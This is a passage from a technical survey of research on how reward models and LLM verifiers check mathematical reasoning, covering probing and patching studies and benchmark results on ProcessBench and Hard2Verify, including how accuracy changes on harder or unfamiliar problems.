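The patch supplied a sign of disagreement that the solution didn't contain, so this shows that the heads drive the verdict, and the model did not get better at finding errors. The intervention was also strong, because the researchers multiplied the weights by 3.1, making them sum to 3.1 instead of 1. As a control they patched six random heads, but none were in layers 12 or 13, so the control can't rule out that other heads in those layers would have had a similar effect.

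### The right sum comes too late

Bertolazzi and colleagues looked for the correct sum in each layer's hidden state by training a separate probe, a simple classifier that reads a piece of information from that state. They trained the probes on solutions with consistent errors. In the general Qwen model, the probes could read the correct sum only in the later layers. The model compares the digits in the middle layers, before the correct sum is fully available, which may explain why it doesn't use a sum that it can compute.

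Evidence from the other models supports this explanation less clearly. Phi did best on consistent errors, and probes had some success in its middle layers, which fits the explanation. But a figure caption in the paper reports the same probe result for Qwen2.5-Math, which did worst.

A repair provides stronger support. The researchers took the general Qwen model's hidden state from layer 22 at the first digit of the stated sum and added it to the state in layer 1 at the second digit. Accuracy on consistent errors rose from 12 to roughly 93 percent, and accuracy on wrong sums did not fall much.

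The choice of positions probably matters. A language model uses its state at each token to predict the next one, so the late layers at the 1 in "16" should be predicting a 3. The repair puts that prediction where the solution has a 6, early enough for the middle layers to compare the two. Similar repairs gave large gains in Qwen2.5-Math and Phi but only a modest one in Llama. This may be partly because Llama doesn't split numbers into digits, so it has no state between the 1 and the 6.

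Heads in layers 23 to 27 can still overcome this timing problem by reading what layer 22 computed at earlier tokens and passing it on to the verdict. The models had not learned to do this reliably, but training might teach them to.

### What this implies for reward models

These experiments establish that a model can compute the right answer and fail to use it when checking, but not that reward models do the same. The models are small, the problems are single additions, and nobody trained the models to score solutions. The models also had to give a verdict immediately. A verifier that first writes out "5 + 8 = 13" has the correct sum in its text, where it is available to even the earliest layers.

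Training also puts more pressure on reward models to catch consistent errors, where a wrong result is carried through to the answer. A policy that writes 5 + 8 = 16 will usually go on to answer 16, so these errors should be common in the training data, and a reward model that only checked whether the numbers matched would have a high loss on them. The Qwen PRM located the first error in most of the flawed solutions on ProcessBench, which would be hard to do by matching numbers alone.

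Nor do the experiments test whether a model uses the question, because all of the errors are visible in the solution alone.

### A check against the question

Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, studied a check that does depend on the question. In the game Countdown, a player combines given numbers to reach a target, such as 28 from 20, 14 and 40. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on this game by reinforcement learning. The model learned to try combinations one at a time and to write "this works" or "not 28" after each.

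Of 576 attention heads, 33 put at least a tenth of their weight on the target number in the question when the model reached a correct solution. Turning off three of them, all in layer 17, stopped the check almost completely in 300 test cases. The model found correct solutions, marked them as failures and kept searching. Turning off random heads served as the control.

These heads appear to do much the same job as consistency heads, comparing one number with another. That is the right check in Countdown, because the question states the target. So comparing numbers is not superficial in itself. Whether it verifies anything depends on the task and on the arithmetic that comes before it. If the model got 28 through a miscalculation, the comparison would presumably still succeed, although Lee and colleagues didn't test this.

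In a general reasoning model with 14 billion parameters, a version of Qwen trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, turning off the corresponding heads mostly just delayed the check. The model first called a correct solution wrong, then wrote "Wait" and corrected itself, so it probably has other ways to verify an answer.

### Errors visible in the solver's hidden states

Other researchers have looked for signs of error inside the model that writes the solution. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) had a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model add pairs of three-digit numbers, and selected the cases so that half its answers were wrong. Probes in the late layers predicted the first digit of the correct sum with more than 90 percent accuracy, even though the model had often written a different digit.

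Sun and colleagues tested whether the probes were doing the addition themselves, which would make this result uninteresting. Probes could read the two original numbers almost perfectly as early as layer 5, but they could read the correct sum only much later. If the probes were doing the addition, they should have been able to produce the sum early too. The researchers still don't claim that the model holds a clean copy of the right answer. They think it more likely that the probes refine partial, noisy information.

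Most probes trained to predict whether the model's answer was right were more than 90 percent accurate. Probes trained on plain sums were also over 80 percent accurate on the steps of word problems. When the model was asked to redo the steps that a probe flagged, it corrected up to 11 percent of the wrong ones and spoiled none of the right ones.

Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, claim more broadly that models internally detect their own errors in competition mathematics. They scored a probe by its AUROC, the chance that it rates a random wrong solution as more suspect than a random right one. Guessing gives 0.5. The probe scored 0.95 on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. On a smaller set of 89 solutions, it scored 0.79 after the first step, compared with 0.59 for a classifier that read the text of that step.

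Problem difficulty could explain much of this. The hidden state contains information about the question, whereas the text classifier received only the first step. A probe that detected hard problems would do well even before the model had made a mistake. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports such a case, in which visible features predicted correctness across questions about as well as hidden states did, but some signal remained in comparisons between two answers to the same question.

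Yuan and colleagues made a similar comparison on 18 problems that the model solved only some of the time. The probe's average suspicion score was 0.48 for wrong solutions and 0.28 for right ones, so it detects more than difficulty. But when the probe was used to choose among 12 solutions to the same problem, its choice was right 62 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent for a random choice and 75 percent for a majority vote. With a 7-billion-parameter model, it did slightly worse than random. Information about difficulty can't help with this choice, because all 12 solutions are to the same problem. A probe with an AUROC of 0.95 should do much better if it were mainly detecting errors.

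The researchers also tried to use the signal to improve the model's reasoning. As the model wrote a new solution, they mixed its hidden states in equal parts with states from a correct solution, and accuracy fell from 65 percent to 0. They conclude that the signal reflects errors but can't be used to correct them. This result is compatible with the repair in *The Validation Gap*, which moved one state between two neighbouring digits and improved a verdict on a finished solution. Mixing in states from a differently worded solution is much cruder and could fail even if the model did use the signal.

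### Errors in the graph of a computation

A probe reads a hidden state but doesn't show how the model computed it. Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, tried to find errors in the computation itself. They replaced each MLP in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with a substitute that closely approximates its output using a small number of active features, some of which people can interpret. For each step the model wrote, they drew a graph of how the features influenced one another and the output. A classifier then used statistics about the graph, such as its density and the number of active features, to predict whether the step was right.

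| Task | Graph method (AUROC) | Best other method (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| True/false expressions | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| Arithmetic expressions | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| GSM8K word problems | 0.70 | 0.63 |

The graphs contain information about errors, but the method is far too inaccurate to use as a verifier. To catch 95 percent of the wrong steps in GSM8K, it would also flag 80 percent of the right ones. Ordinary probes on hidden states reached only 0.56 on these steps, while Yuan and colleagues report 0.81 for whole solutions from a Llama model of the same size, although on harder problems. Such a gap is expected if the probes' success on whole solutions depends heavily on the difficulty of the problem.

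The classifier learned signs of error specific to each task. When trained on arithmetic expressions, it reached only 0.57 on GSM8K, and when trained on GSM8K, it reached 0.55 on arithmetic. Training on all three tasks together restored most of the accuracy. A method that tested whether a step follows from the previous ones should transfer better between tasks, so the classifier is itself a learned pattern matcher, though it matches patterns in the model's computation rather than its text.

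In one case, the graph also suggested a cause for the error. Given 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model correctly computed 5 + 9 = 14 but then multiplied by 7 too early. The researchers found that a feature associated with multiplication was unusually active. When they set it to zero, the model added 7 first and correctly answered 147. They corrected another error by strengthening a feature that was too weak. These corrections show that such features can cause errors, but two cases are too few to tell how often they do.

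### Inside judges and trained reward models

Similar work on models used to score text is rare, and little of it concerns reasoning. *Beyond Scores* (Vasava and Jiang, 2026) applied activation patching to two judges, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, that rate summaries of news articles from 1 to 5. GPT-4o inserted errors into the summaries, such as misspellings, wrong names and wrong numbers. In both judges, the early layers registered the error at the altered word, and attention heads in the middle layers passed the information to the last token. The rating became readable only at layer 25 or 26 of 32.

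Vasava and Jiang conclude that the judges follow a structured procedure and don't simply map surface features to ratings. Their results don't rule out reliance on surface features, because misspellings and wrong names affected the rating by broadly the same route. A name is wrong only if it disagrees with the article, so editing the article and leaving the summary alone would directly test whether the judges compare the two. The researchers also kept only the pairs where the error changed the rating, so the results don't cover errors that left it unchanged.

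Some of the components a model uses to judge text are specific to the format in which it answers. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) identified 17 attention heads that matter when a model judges whether a sentence is grammatical. Only three of them were used for the evaluation both when the model gave a numerical rating and when it named a category.

For trained reward models, Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, describes research of this kind as almost non-existent and provides tools for it. In a typical reward model, the score is

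$$r = w \cdot h + b,$$

where $h$ is the final hidden state at the last token, and $w$ and $b$ are learned numbers. Since $h$ is the sum of what every component added, the score splits exactly into one contribution per component, which makes it tempting to treat the largest contributions as the reasons for the score.

Nadaf tested that idea on two 8-billion-parameter reward models for chatbot responses, using about 695 pairs of better and worse responses. How much a component contributed to the score did not predict how much the score changed when Nadaf patched that component. The average rank correlation was −0.26 for one model and −0.03 for the other. One likely reason is that other components compensate for the change. Anyone who claims that a reward model checks reasoning because some component contributes heavily to the score would therefore need to support the claim with a patching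 experiment.

*SAFER* (2025) and *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) break a reward model's hidden states into features that people can read. They deal with safety and general human preferences, so they don't address whether a score reflects valid reasoning.

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* analyses how training on one example changes the score of another response. If the hidden states stay fixed, the change depends on the responses only through those states. If the final state is almost the same whether a solution carries forward a sum of 13 or 16, training only the scoring layer will barely separate the two solutions' scores, however many labels it uses. Training usually adjusts the whole network, so a reward model could learn to represent the correct sum in its final state. Probes and patching on solutions with consistent errors could show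 whether a PRM for mathematics has learned to do this.

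## Do reward models keep their accuracy on unfamiliar problems?

A reward model that checks reasoning should stay accurate on a new kind of problem as long as it can follow the mathematics. One that has learned what correct solutions usually look like should become less accurate as problems and solutions become less like its training data. But a careful human marker also makes more mistakes on olympiad proofs than on school arithmetic, so a drop in accuracy is evidence of pattern matching only if difficulty didn't cause it.

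### Four kinds of unfamiliarity

A problem can be unfamiliar to a reward model because it is harder than the problems in the training data, newer than the data, or from another subject, such as physics for a model trained on mathematics. Newness matters because a model may have memorized the published solution to an old problem. Even when the problem is familiar, the solution may not be, because a stronger or otherwise different policy wrote it.

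Studies often change several of these at once, for practical reasons. Researchers who want problems that no model has read take them from recent competitions, whose problems are hard. Weak policies fail at these problems, so the researchers collect solutions from the strongest models available, and these solutions are long. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) built the *Hard2Verify* benchmark this way. Its solutions average about 2,000 tokens, according to *Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026). In the older ProcessBench, they average 264 tokens for grade-school problems and about 760 for olympiad problems.

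### Harder problems within one benchmark

ProcessBench allows a comparison in which fewer things change. All of its problems have been public for years, and they range from grade-school level (GSM8K) to olympiad level (OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH). *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) reports the F1 scores below. GenPRM and GPRM are generative verifiers, and the other two models return only scores.

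| Model | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork PRM, 7B | 70.8 | 53.6 | 22.9 | 21.0 |
| Qwen PRM trained on PRM800K, 7B | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 |
| GenPRM, 7B | 73.7 | 77.9 | 71.8 | 73.8 |
| GPRM, 4B | 73.1 | 77.5 | 71.5 | 75.1 |

The Skywork model's score falls by 50 points from GSM8K to Omni-MATH. The share of correct solutions it accepts drops from 82.9 to 41.9 percent, so the fall isn't due to greater leniency. The share of first errors it locates drops from 61.8 to 14.0 percent, partly because longer solutions have more steps to choose from.

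GenPRM and GPRM do about as well on olympiad problems as on school problems, so greater difficulty doesn't lower every verifier's score. But these results are weak evidence of how well they would do on new problems. Wang and colleagues point out that the test problems are old enough that a verifier may have memorised their solutions.

### Leaving one difficulty level out of training

An experimenter can separate novelty from difficulty by keeping the test problems fixed and changing whether the training data include problems of the same difficulty. Yu, Li and Wang (2025) did this in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* with MATH, whose problems range from Level 1 to Level 5. They trained models on all five levels, on all but Level 4, and on all but Level 5.

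Yu and colleagues used the reward model to guide a search. The policy generates several possible next steps for each unfinished solution, the reward model scores the candidates, and the search keeps only the highest-scoring ones. This repeats until the solutions are finished. The alternative is repeated sampling, in which the policy generates the same number of complete solutions without a reward model. They measured coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct finished solution.

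The experiments used an outcome reward model and a process reward model trained on the Math-Shepherd labels. Search beat repeated sampling at every level with one finished solution, but did worse at every level with 32. The table shows how many percentage points search's coverage fell below that of repeated sampling when the policy was a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeekMath.

| Reward model | Test level | Level included in training | Level left out |
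|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-trained | 4 | 19.3 | 25.8 |
| Outcome-trained | 5 | 23.9 | 32.8 |
| PRM | 4 | 43.8 | 46.1 |
| PRM | 5 | 37.8 | 39.1 |

Yu and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar problems worsen the shortfall for both reward models. The evidence is reasonable for the outcome-trained model, whose shortfall increases by 6.5 and 8.9 points. The PRM's shortfall increases by only 2.3 points at Level 4 and 1.3 points at Level 5, or about three of the 128 Level 4 test problems and two of the 134 Level 5 test problems.

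The PRM did far worse overall, but most of its shortfall was already there on levels it had trained on, so unfamiliarity can't be the main cause. Yu and colleagues suspect the cause was its training labels, which were noisy and sometimes missing. The small change for the PRM doesn't show that it is robust, since a model that already discards so many good solutions has less accuracy to lose. With one finished solution, its advantage on Level 5 problems was 5.0 points when training had left them out, compared with 2.5 when training had included them.

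Even the outcome-trained model's results don't isolate the reward model, because Yu and colleagues also trained the policy without the missing level. A weaker policy writes fewer candidates that can lead to the right answer, which makes it easier to lose all of them. Suppose a scorer picks 8 of 64 candidates at random. If 32 of the candidates are good, it loses them all about 0.2 percent of the time. If only 2 are good, it loses both with probability

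$$\frac{56 \times 55}{64 \times 63} \approx 0.76.$$

A scorer of constant quality would therefore look much worse wherever the policy is weak, which exaggerates the effect of difficulty. When training included all levels, the outcome-trained model's shortfall grew from 3.1 points on Level 1 to 23.9 on Level 5. This increase is more than twice the effect of leaving Level 5 out of training, but some of it would occur even if the model judged hard problems as accurately as easy ones.

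Yu and colleagues also tested a weighted lottery in place of always keeping the top-scoring candidates. At their highest setting, a candidate with a score of 1 was only about 10 percent more likely to be drawn than one with a score of 0, so the choice was nearly random. The lottery still kept a good candidate more often than the strict choice did, by 6.1 points with all levels in training and by 11.2 points with either level left out. The outcome-trained model's ranking was apparently less useful on the missing levels. Part of the lottery's advantage may come from variety, because top-scoring candidates can resemble one another and share the same mistake.

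### Changing only the verifier's training

*Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) avoids a changing policy by using a fixed set of candidate solutions. A majority vote among the candidates solved 42.9 percent of the hard geometry problems. An outcome verifier with 7 billion parameters, trained on easy and medium problems, raised this to 46.2 percent. When the training data also included hard problems, the same kind of verifier averaged 53.4 percent over three training runs.

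The candidates were equally difficult to judge in both cases, so the 7.2-point difference measures what the first verifier lost by never training on hard problems. Comparing only its results on easy and hard problems would not have revealed this loss, because it gained almost as much over majority voting on hard problems (3.3 points) as in the corresponding test on easy and medium ones (3.6 points). Hard problems leave more room for improvement, but the verifier achieved little of it.

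Verifiers can also lose accuracy on unfamiliar problems that are easier than the ones they were trained on. A verifier trained only on hard problems did about as well on them as the verifier with mixed training, but it did worse on easy and medium problems, which difficulty can't explain.

### Recent olympiad proofs

*Hard2Verify* changes almost every condition at once. Pandit and colleagues took 80 problems from ten competitions, including the International Mathematical Olympiad and the Putnam, and collected solutions from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, then among the strongest models. They kept 200 solutions, and mathematicians spent more than 500 hours marking all 1,860 steps. The markers counted a step as wrong if it contained a mistake, depended on an earlier mistake, or relied on a claim without enough justification. By this standard, 58 percent of the steps were right.

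The researchers tested 29 verifiers on marking every step, judging whole solutions, and finding the first wrong step. Each score is the harmonic mean of the true positive rate (the share of right items accepted) and the true negative rate (the share of wrong items rejected).

| Model | Every step | Whole solution | First wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.8 | 89.5 | 69.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.1 | 85.5 | 52.5 |
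| gpt-oss-120B | 74.6 | 83.7 | 60.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.4 | 73.4 | 39.3 |
| Qwen PRM, 72B | 35.5 | 64.9 | 37.3 |
| Qwen PRM, 7B | 42.4 | 57.6 | 32.5 |
| Skywork PRM, 7B | 34.1 | 29.8 | 8.4 |

The larger Qwen PRM scored 78.3 on ProcessBench, where the task is also to find the first wrong step, and 37.3 on *Hard2Verify*. A guesser that declares half of all solutions free of errors and otherwise picks one of nine steps at random would score about 10. The Qwen PRM is well above that level, and the Skywork PRM is close to it. Pandit and colleagues call the Qwen PRM's score well below random guessing, but they use a baseline of 50, which is right for yes-or-no verdicts and much too high when the guesser has to name the step.

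Among the general language models in the test, weak verifiers failed by passing nearly every step. Pandit and colleagues published the ordinary average $A$ of the two rates as well as the harmonic mean $F$, and together these determine the rates themselves:

$$A \pm \sqrt{A(A - F)}.$$

Llama 3.3 70B had $A = 0.543$ and $F = 0.184$ on step marking, which means it accepted about 98 percent of correct steps but rejected only 10 percent of wrong ones. The same model had scored 58.0 on ProcessBench.

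The Qwen PRM failed differently. Applying the formula to its last two scores shows that it accepted 56 percent of the entirely correct solutions. It rejected 78 percent of the flawed ones but located the first mistake in only 28 percent of them. It often rejected a flawed solution without finding the actual error, either because it detected a problem but not its location or because it raised a false alarm. These rates don't fit a model that gives high scores to anything fluent, because frontier models' solutions are fluent whether they are right or wrong.

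The fall from 78.3 to 37.3 also overstates the effect of new problems. The ProcessBench score averages over easy and hard problems, and PRMs that return only scores tend to do worse on the hard ones. The marking standards differ too. *LeanPRM* notes that ProcessBench counts a missing justification as an error only if it affects the validity of the solution. Some steps marked wrong in *Hard2Verify* would therefore be marked right in ProcessBench. Finally, 78.5 percent of the *Hard2Verify* solutions answer open-ended questions, compared with 10.3 percent in ProcessBench, and a PRM trained to predict whether a solution will reach a known answer has had little training on proofs.

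### Results from 2026

The best scores for marking every step have hardly changed in a year. When Wang and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the original prompt from *Hard2Verify*, it scored 85.3, about the same as GPT-5. Their own prompt gave a score of 83.9, with a 95 percent margin of error of 2.8 points. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 73.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro 69.5, and GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model, 69.4.

The prompt probably explains part of the differences between studies. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 83.1 with the original prompt. Its successor scored 14 points lower with Wang and colleagues' prompt, but is unlikely to be that much worse at checking proofs. Their prompt asks for a list of specific defects, and most models listed too few. Gemini 3.1 Pro missed 43.5 percent of the wrong steps. When three copies of gpt-oss-120b debated their lists and agreed on a verdict, they scored 82.3, while each copy alone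 scored 67 to 69.

*LeanPRM* reports results for newer models on whole solutions, using the ordinary average of the two rates. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 86.0 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 85.5. GPT-5 had scored 89.7 on the same measure a year earlier, though with a different prompt. Some of the remaining disagreement may come from the human labels, which would limit every model's score. Problems from 2024 and 2025 may also be in these newer models' training data, so they are no longer certain to be new to the verifier.

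Models still have difficulty judging advanced proofs. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 888 proofs of undergraduate and doctoral-level problems. Language models wrote all the proofs, and experts marked them. The last column counts a rejection only if the model's explanation also matched the experts' analysis.

| Model | Valid proofs accepted (%) | Invalid proofs rejected (%) | Rejected for the right reasons (%) |
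|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 78.9 | 73.3 | 55.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1 | 70.6 | 55.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0 | 49.0 | 39.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4 | 37.9 | 35.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.2 | 38.7 | 32.0 |

About a quarter of GPT-5.5's correct rejections came with an inadequate explanation, so a test that counts only verdicts would overstate how well it checks proofs. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted most of the invalid proofs, even though it was the second-best model at proving the undergraduate problems.

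These rates would probably be better on an ordinary sample of proofs. Kong and colleagues chose the test cases by having a language model judge each proof several times and favouring proofs on which its verdicts varied. This selects for errors that are hard to recognise, whether or not the problem is unfamiliar.

Success on olympiad problems also doesn't predict success on research papers. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of checking proofs with GPT-5.4 mini. The direct method judged the proof as written, while the block method first rewrote it as self-contained blocks and checked each separately. On the olympiad problems in *Hard2Verify*, both methods found around 90 percent of the wrong steps when a step counted as wrong if any of eight runs flagged it. On 100 research papers containing 109 errors that their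 authors later corrected, the direct method found clearly fewer errors than the block method.

Evidence on other subjects is thinner. Wang and colleagues also used DeltaBench, which covers science, coding and general reasoning, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 58.4 there, about 15 points lower than on *Hard2Verify*. But the benchmarks differ in more than subject, since DeltaBench contains long reasoning traces instead of polished solutions. Zhang and colleagues trained the 14-billion-parameter version of GPRM on mathematics and then had it search failed runs by AI agents for the earliest mistake. It found the right step in 54.0 percent of runs, compared with 45.0 percent for the best method based on GPT-4.1. They didn't test the same model before its mathematical training, so it's unclear how much of that skill carried over from mathematics.

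### What a reward model relies on when a case is new

Accuracy scores show that a verifier fails on new cases without showing what it relies on when it does. The chatbot reward models that Verhoeven and colleagues trained relied on length and compliance when they judged unseen pairs of responses. The researchers also measured how strongly the models memorised a pair, by comparing the 20 models that trained on it with the 5 that didn't:

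$$M = P(\text{correct} \mid \text{pair in training}) - P(\text{correct} \mid \text{pair held out}),$$

where "correct" means that the model prefers the same response as the person did. Suppose a person preferred a one-word answer to a long one. If models that trained on the pair have an average probability of 0.9 of getting it right, and the others 0.3, then $M = 0.6$.

Pairs like this were typical of the strongly memorised ones in one of the two datasets. The models got these exceptions right mainly when the pairs were in their training data, and were misled by length and compliance on unseen ones. A reward model can therefore do well on its training data by combining a simple rule with memorised exceptions, but memorising those exceptions doesn't help it judge a new pair.

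The models also memorised incidental details of how the data was collected, such as which language model had written a response in one dataset. In the other dataset, the strongest effect of this kind came from a group of less-educated users, nearly all recruited in a second wave. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in English proficiency or topics that would explain why this group's preferences were harder to predict.

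The models memorised easy pairs most, meaning those where people rated one response much higher than the other. Verhoeven and colleagues would instead expect an ideal model to reserve memorisation for pairs with similar ratings. For one dataset, however, the training objective used the size of the rating difference, which may explain part of this result.

The study is better evidence of how shortcuts can survive training than of how reward models treat unfamiliar mathematics. The held-out pairs came from different users of the same datasets, so they were only mildly unfamiliar. Each pair was left out of the training data for just five models, which makes the estimates noisy, and the links between features and accuracy are only correlations. A simple preference for length also doesn't explain the Qwen PRM's behaviour on *Hard2Verify*, where it rejected 44 percent of the entirely correct solutions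 even though they came from models that write long answers. It may have learned a different shortcut, such as treating an unusual style of solution as a sign of error, but nobody has tested this.

### Novelty, difficulty or better-disguised errors

The best evidence that training data explain part of the drop on *Hard2Verify* comes from *LeanPRM*, which trained two copies of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with the same method and number of updates. One copy learned from the human labels in PRM800K, and the other from proofs written by Claude models and labeled by the proof checker Lean. In the table, the ProcessBench column gives F1 scores, and the other two columns give the average of the two rates for whole solutions. IMO-GradingBench consists of graded attempts at olympiad-level proofs.

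| Training data | ProcessBench | *Hard2Verify* | IMO-GradingBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.3 | 37.1 | 53.8 |
| PRM800K | 83.0 | 63.1 | 57.0 |
| Lean-labelled proofs | 74.9 | 72.8 | 66.4 |

The model trained on PRM800K is 8.1 points better than the other model on ProcessBench and 9.7 points worse on *Hard2Verify*. Both models scored the same solutions, so difficulty can't explain why the order reverses. A copy trained for longer, first on other data and then on the Lean-labelled proofs, reached 79.0 on *Hard2Verify*, only 2 points below Claude Opus 5. Small models can therefore do much better on *Hard2Verify* than most 2025 results suggested.

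The comparison still doesn't identify which kind of unfamiliarity was responsible. The Lean-labelled data differ from PRM800K in problem type, policy and marking standard. Their standard is stricter, counting an unjustified assumption as an error even when the conclusion is true. A verifier trained on such data may do better on *Hard2Verify* partly because it has learned this standard. However, *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) reports that merely telling an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to be as critical as possible, using a prompt adapted for ProcessBench, did not improve its performance on *Hard2Verify*.

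In the studies that changed only the training data, novelty lowered accuracy by 7.2 points in geometry and by 9.7 points for the two Qwen models on *Hard2Verify*. In the search experiments, where the policy changed too, it lowered coverage by 6.5 to 8.9 points for the outcome-trained model and by close to zero for the PRM. The measures differ, so these numbers can't be subtracted from the Qwen PRM's 41-point fall, but they make it doubtful that novelty accounts for most of it. The Skywork PRM lost 50 points between the easiest and hardest parts of ProcessBench, without any new problems.

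Better-disguised errors probably account for some of the rest. Pandit and colleagues used three frontier models as verifiers, and all three were better at catching Claude Sonnet 4's mistakes than those of the two stronger models. But Sonnet 4 and the stronger models each wrote their own solutions, so the mistakes differed in kind as well as in how well the surrounding text hid them.

Separating these causes would require old and new problems of matched difficulty, solutions to both from the same weak and strong policies, and a single marking standard. Comparing reward models' accuracy on one policy's solutions to old and new problems would then measure the effect of novelty, and comparing their accuracy across policies on the same problems would measure the effect of which policy wrote the solution. *Hard2Verify* has only new problems and strong policies, while ProcessBench has only old problems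 and mostly weaker policies.

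## Do verifiers that reason before judging check the problem?

Generative verifiers score highest on *Hard2Verify*. Writing out the work can give consistency heads a correct result to compare against, but the written assessment may still not address the question, and the verdict may not follow from the assessment.

### Solving the problem or following the steps

A generative verifier can judge a solution in two ways. In the version of the pen problem where the last pen is free, the correct change is 26 dollars, but the solution gives 22. The verifier can solve the problem itself, get 26, and reject the solution because the answers differ. Or it can check the solution line by line and flag "7 × 4 = 28", because Ana pays for only 6 pens.

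A verifier needs the question to work out its own answer and compare it with the one given. If it follows the steps instead, it uses the question only if it checks where the numbers come from. If it checks only that each line follows from the one before, it will accept 22, because the arithmetic is right.

The drawback of comparing answers is that the verifier has to be able to solve the problem. Suppose it solves a share $s$ of a set of equally hard problems. When it gets one wrong, its answer matches the wrong answer it is judging with probability $c$. If it accepts a solution exactly when the answers match, its true positive rate (TPR) and true negative rate (TNR) are

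$$\text{TPR} = s, \qquad \text{TNR} = 1 - (1 - s)\,c.$$

With $s = 0.4$ and $c = 0.1$, the verifier accepts only 40 percent of correct solutions but rejects 94 percent of wrong ones. If $c$ rises to 0.9 because the verifier and the policy make the same mistakes, the verifier rejects only 46 percent of wrong ones.

Comparing answers also lets through a right answer reached through invalid steps, and it doesn't work for proofs, which have no final answer to compare.

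### Hard problems and strong policies

*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) measured both rates for GPT-4o and 14 open language models with 2 billion to 72 billion parameters. Its 12 benchmarks contained 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 college-level knowledge questions and 901 problems that test reasoning in ordinary language. Each model wrote 64 solutions to every problem, then judged a sample of all the models' solutions without seeing the answer key. The study rated a problem as harder when fewer of these solutions were correct.

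Verifiers rejected a larger share of correct solutions when problems were harder. Gupta and Joshi report that one verifier wrongly rejected 0.6 percent of correct solutions in the easiest quarter of problems and 49.0 percent in the hardest. Across the 15 models, the true negative rate showed no clear trend with difficulty. A verifier that compares answers would behave this way if $c$ is small, because $s$ then has a large effect on the true positive rate and little effect on the true negative rate.

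In one of the hard problems, Alice and Bob each have a bag of five balls of different colours. Alice moves a random ball from her bag to Bob's, and Bob then moves a random ball back. The chance that the bags end up with the same contents is 1/3. When GPT-4o judged a correct solution, it confirmed that Bob chooses from 6 balls and that 2 of them would make the contents match. It then gave the probability as 1/5 and rejected the solution. If it had followed the steps to the end, it would have accepted the solution, since 2/6 is 1/3.

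To see how common this is, Zhou and colleagues had another model, GPT-4.1-mini, read GPT-4o's assessments of 5,000 correct solutions at each of four difficulty levels. In 39.1 percent of its wrong rejections on hard problems, GPT-4o made a mistake while working out all or part of its own answer. Zhou and colleagues conclude that such mistakes are a major cause of wrong rejections.

The figure doesn't fully establish the cause. GPT-4.1-mini's instructions were to count an assessment as mistaken if it contradicted the known answer, and an argument against a correct solution will often do that, whichever error it started from. GPT-4o may sometimes have raised a bad objection first and then produced a wrong answer to fit it. The other 61 percent of wrong rejections need a different explanation.

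The strength of the model that wrote the solution mattered most when the solution was wrong. As a verifier, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68 percent of the wrong mathematics solutions from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, but only 17 percent of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. Both figures come from the same problems, which every model had got wrong at least once, so the drop isn't due to harder problems. Errors in the answer key could explain some of it, because an answer marked wrong is more likely to be correct if it came from a strong model. Pandit and colleagues saw a similar pattern with frontier verifiers on *Hard2Verify*.

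The Qwen verifier caught a mistake in one solution and missed a mistake in another solution to the same problem. Two people each choose a number at random from the first six primes, and the question asks for the probability that the sum is even. The answer is 13/18. The small Llama model listed the cases correctly, but then added the probability of an odd sum to those of the even sums and answered 1. The verifier pointed out the contradiction, worked out 13/18 and rejected the solution. GPT-4o's solution left out the case where both people choose 2, the only even prime, and answered 25/36. The verifier accepted this solution and repeated its claim that both numbers must be odd.

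The verifier could solve the problem, but it checked the second solution by following its steps, none of which covered the missing case. To find that case, it would have had to go back to the question, which lets both people choose the same number. Such omissions probably make up a larger share of a strong policy's mistakes than of a weak one's, since Zhou and colleagues found that stronger models less often contradict themselves or make basic arithmetic errors.

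Some other results suggest that verifiers often fail to use answers they could work out. In the formula above, neither rate can be lower than $s$, so their average can't be either. On medium-difficulty problems, Qwen3-32B solved around 80 percent, but its two rates averaged only about 75 percent. On the easiest problems, Qwen3-32B and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model both solved nearly everything, yet their averages differed by about 10 points. At least one of them would have judged more accurately by solving the problems without looking at the solutions and then comparing answers.

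Changing the prompt made little difference to these patterns. The researchers gave the 72-billion-parameter Qwen verifier one prompt that required it to solve the problem first and another that asked it to check the solution step by step. With both prompts, it still accepted fewer correct solutions on harder problems and rejected fewer wrong ones from stronger policies. But a prompt doesn't fully control the method, because a model told to check each step can still work out its own answer.

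Two Qwen3 models that reason at length before answering showed the same patterns, except that they also rejected more wrong solutions as the problems became easier. That would happen if they relied on their own answers more often, because the true negative rate rises with $s$ whenever $c$ is above zero.

### Checking solutions from the same family of models

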